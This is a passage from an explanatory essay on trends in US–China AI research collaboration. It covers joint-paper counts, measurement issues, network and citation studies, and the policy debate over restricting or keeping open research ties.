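The 2022 edition appeared in March 2022, when databases were still adding papers from 2021. If the count for 2020 had stayed at 10,000, another 550 papers for 2021 would have turned the fall into a 2.1% rise. The same edition showed slight declines between most other pairs of countries, which also suggests an indexing delay. Raymond Perrault, who co-chaired the index's steering committee, said at the time that it was unclear whether the dip reflected a lag in the data, a temporary disruption or something more lasting.

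The later figures are therefore more reliable, and they show a sharp slowdown. Joint AI papers had quintupled between 2010 and 2021, growing by about 16% a year.

Differences in how AI is defined affect the counts more than indexing delay does. In January 2025 The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* gave the Georgetown observatory's total for the previous decade as more than 46,000 joint papers, or about 4,600 a year, still the most for any pair of countries. By the AI Index's earlier figures, there were about 30,000 from 2019 to 2021 alone, so the two sources almost certainly use different definitions or coverage.

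CSET's coverage has also changed since then. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence*, last updated in October 2025, includes papers in English and Chinese in its country totals. Its *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) includes only papers with an English title or abstract. This change should remove few joint papers, because most papers with American authors have an English abstract, but it could remove many purely Chinese ones. The joint share of Chinese output would then rise even if scientists collaborated no more than before.

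US official statistics use a narrower definition of AI than the AI Index does. Boothby and Schneider (2024), in *International Collaboration in Selected Critical and Emerging Fields*, found 12,642 US papers on AI in Scopus for 2022, of which 39% had a foreign co-author. Even if all of those co-authors had been in China, there would have been fewer than 5,000 joint papers, about half the AI Index's count for 2021.

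### Evidence since 2021

In the official figures, the share of China's AI papers with a foreign co-author also fell, from 23% in 2015 to 16% in 2022, after rising from 7% in 2009. The US share rose from 24% in 2003 to 39% in 2022. As in science generally, the Chinese share fell because domestic work grew rapidly. China published 42,524 AI papers in 2022, more than three times the US total.

China is the main partner of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union in AI research, but it relies less on collaboration with them than they do on collaboration with China. Daniel Hook of Digital Science reported both findings in July 2025, using the Dimensions database, and Ellis (2025) summarises his report in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*. China's AI output in 2024 matched that of the other three combined, so it could be their largest partner even while its ties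 with them were weakening. The ranking therefore does not show whether joint papers are increasing or decreasing.

MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, identified nearly 37,000 joint European–Chinese English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022 and found that their share of European output had doubled.

Two studies from 2026 describe a break in the early 2020s. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), writing in the journal *Science and Public Policy*, examined 1.4 million AI papers in Web of Science and divided them into four phases:

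| Years | Phase |
|---|---|
| 2000–2009 | A network led by Western countries |
| 2010–2016 | China's rise as a second centre |
| 2017–2021 | Peak collaboration, despite political strain |
| 2022–2025 | A strategic split |

The study concludes that China leads in the number of papers, while the United States keeps more influence over the network's structure. The phases describe collaboration among all countries, so a split from 2022 does not by itself mean there were fewer US–China papers. Papers from 2025 were probably still missing from the index when the study was written.

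Li, Jin and colleagues studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024. They link a fall in machine learning's international share after 2020 to weaker collaboration between China and the United States, citing the AI Index's figure of 2.1% growth in that collaboration. The figure only weakly supports their explanation, because it covers a single year and shows slower growth rather than a fall.

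Simon and Wagner found that joint papers on neural-network applications fell by more than half over a decade, the clearest sign of an actual decline. Neural networks are central to modern AI, but researchers in many other fields use them too, and work on one topic may have moved to another as the methods changed.

The number of joint papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has changed little recently. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found 134 joint papers among 4,497 in 2024 and 141 among 5,290 in 2025, so their share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. Changes this small could easily be due to chance. Conference papers appear faster than many journal articles, so a break in collaboration after 2022 should have shown up in NeurIPS papers by 2025. If there was a large drop, it happened before 2024 or outside the conference.

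### Fewer joint papers than chance would produce

Joint AI papers can become more common and still fall further below what the size of the two countries would suggest. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) tested this with nearly two million AI papers from OpenAlex, published between 1990 and 2021.

For each year they built a network in which two countries are linked if their scientists wrote a paper together, and the strength of the link is the number of such papers. They then generated 500 random networks. In these, each country kept roughly its real number of partner countries and its real total of joint papers with all partners, but chance decided how those papers were distributed among the partners. The average across the random networks gives the expected number of papers for each pair. They express the gap between the real and expected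 numbers as a z-score:

z = (actual joint papers − expected joint papers) ÷ standard deviation across the random networks

If the random networks produced an average of 12,000 US–China papers, with a standard deviation of 2,000, and the actual number was 9,000, the z-score would be −1.5. These numbers are invented, but the real score was also negative, and it became more negative between 2000 and 2021. The actual number of joint papers grew throughout that period, and from 2008 it was the largest for any pair of countries, but the number expected from the random networks grew faster.

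The method corrects for a problem with raw counts, which don't show how much a partner matters to a country's research. In 2021 Italian scientists wrote 198 AI papers with French colleagues and Tunisian scientists wrote 52, but these made up about 5% of Italy's international total and almost 15% of Tunisia's. France therefore matters more to Tunisian AI research than to Italian.

Gallo and colleagues interpret the US–China result as two countries holding back from collaboration, but rivalry may be only part of the reason. The gap was already widening in the early 2000s, long before the China Initiative, and most of the largest AI producers drifted apart. Even Britain, Germany, France and Italy wrote no more papers together than chance would predict. Large producers may tend to work with smaller neighbours instead.

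This result differs from the NCSES index for science as a whole, which put US–China collaboration at about its expected level in 2022. The two methods define "expected" differently, so the contrast does not prove that AI researchers are unusually reluctant to work together. The study's AI papers end in 2021, so it cannot show whether the gap widened faster after that.

Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while India, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Poland did the opposite. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel strengthened their ties with both, and their scientists may carry ideas between the two even if direct US–China collaboration declines.

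### Whether joint papers are better papers

AI papers written jointly by American and Chinese scientists attract more citations than similar papers by either side alone. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2023) studied 5.4 million AI papers from 2000–2020 in Microsoft Academic Graph, a bibliographic database. It assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who usually heads the laboratory, and measured impact by citations in the first two years.

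Joint papers tend to have more authors and to come from better-known institutions, which could raise their citations. The researchers therefore matched each joint paper with papers from the same year that had the same team size and last-author affiliation but no co-author from the other country. From 2005 to 2018, Chinese-led papers with American co-authors consistently received more citations than their matches. American-led papers with Chinese co-authors had no such advantage in the first decade, but in the last four years their advantage was about as large as that of the Chinese-led papers.

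This does not establish that collaboration made the papers better. Matching on the last author's institution does not account for individual authors' ability, and the strongest scientists may be the most likely to find partners abroad. The study's migration results make this plausible. Scientists who had moved between the two countries were more experienced, productive and highly cited than colleagues who had not, and they collaborated far more with the country they had left. Among AI scientists in China, 54% of those who had come from the United States later worked with US-based co-authors, compared with 3% of similar scientists who had not. In the United States, the figures were 42% for scientists who had come from China and 1.5% for the others.

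AlShebli and colleagues tested one kind of selection. Working across many time zones is difficult, so scientists might finish only their most promising joint projects. If that explained the extra citations, papers by South Korean and Canadian scientists, who face a similar time difference, should show the same advantage, but they did not. However, the test covers the selection of projects, not of people, and there are far fewer South Korean–Canadian papers than US–China ones, which makes a real advantage harder to detect.

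A paper with authors in two countries can also gain citations because it reaches colleagues in both. In that case, results would spread less widely with fewer joint papers, even if the research were no worse.

### The cases for restriction and openness

Supporters of restriction worry less about the published papers, which anyone can read, than about collaborators learning how to run experiments, prepare data and avoid failed approaches while writing them. ASPI points to its 2018 work on Australian universities collaborating with the Chinese military. The Chinese partners were often at universities that appeared to be civilian, and Australian government grants supported some of the joint research. In AI, this concern is harder to confine to particular projects, because a method for recognising objects in images can be used in a hospital or a weapon.

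The concern extends beyond the armed forces. Members of Congress who want to revive the China Initiative refer to "China's malign ambitions to steal American research". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said in Axios' *The stakes of a swift U.S.-China decoupling* (2020) that the openness of the American system "has been exploited", and asked whether it could be kept in a more resilient form. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, had concluded in a report that it could.

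ASPI sees the fall in collaboration as a sign that democratic governments' policies are having an effect. The fall is evidence that scientists changed their behaviour, but it doesn't show how much sensitive knowledge the policies protected. ASPI also warns that restrictions could cut the United States and its allies off from new centres of innovation and weaken their influence over how technology develops.

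The first argument for openness is that the ability to attract and keep foreign scientists is a lasting American advantage, as Simon (2026) argues in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*. Since the US research system depends on this ability more than the Chinese system does, restrictions may harm the United States more than China. AlShebli and colleagues report that China was the largest source of AI scientists moving to the United States in 2000–2020. A government could welcome Chinese scientists while discouraging joint papers, but the migration figures suggest that the two are hard to separate, since scientists who move are the most likely to write with colleagues in the country they left.

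Simon and Wagner also argue that ending collaboration would make Chinese science harder for Americans to follow. This matters more now than a decade ago. Hook found that Chinese AI research received more than 40% of global citation attention in 2024, though some of that comes from Chinese scientists citing one another. Americans could still read the published papers, but they would lose the informal knowledge that comes from working together, such as which results are reliable and what a laboratory plans to do next.

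Some proposals aim to restrict only the riskiest work. CSIS's *Research Collaboration in an Era of Strategic Competition* recommends keeping research as open as possible while protecting intellectual property, research integrity and national security. Wagner and Simon (2026), in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, propose that scientists, security officers and government representatives sort research by risk, with the highest category considered too dangerous for collaboration. They want this to replace suspicion of all work with China. AI research would be hard to sort this way because a general method may have no obvious military use when the project begins.

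Safety research may be an exception to the rivalry, since an accident with a powerful AI system could harm both countries. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues for joint work on how to govern AI, but says the US government has shifted from talking about "safety", which implies a shared risk, to "security", which implies an advantage to protect. At the United Nations in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI, while China supported multilateral oversight.

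A year later the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that they planned the next exchange for November. The agreement could make contact between safety researchers less politically risky, but talks between officials do not fund joint research or protect the scientists who do it.

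### Exchange without co-authorship

American and Chinese scientists also use each other's work without writing papers together. AI citations between the two countries have risen steadily since the 1990s, and since 2008 they have outnumbered those between any other pair of countries. Gallo and colleagues find that these citations, too, are below the level expected from each country's citation totals, and that the gap is growing. Researchers in both countries are citing more of each other's work but giving relatively more attention to work from elsewhere, including their countries' allies.

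Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, also connect AI research in the two countries. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese laboratories initially built their language models on Llama, released by the American company Meta. Chinese models now also appear in American research. At NeurIPS in 2025, WIRED found Llama in 106 papers with authors at Chinese institutions, and Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in 63 papers with authors at American ones. The transformer, the Google-designed architecture behind most language models, appeared in 292 of the Chinese papers, about twice the number of joint US–China papers there.

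Using a downloaded model is a weaker form of exchange than working together. The user gets the finished model but may learn little about the data or failed experiments behind it, and the developer may never know who used it. The exchange also depends on companies continuing to release their models.

Much AI research never becomes a paper. ETO's *Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics* covers only publications and omits many in Chinese. Companies keep some of their most valuable methods secret, and engineers who change employers can take knowledge with them that no database records. A fall in joint papers could therefore mean that scientists stopped working together, or that AI researchers in both countries moved to companies that publish less.
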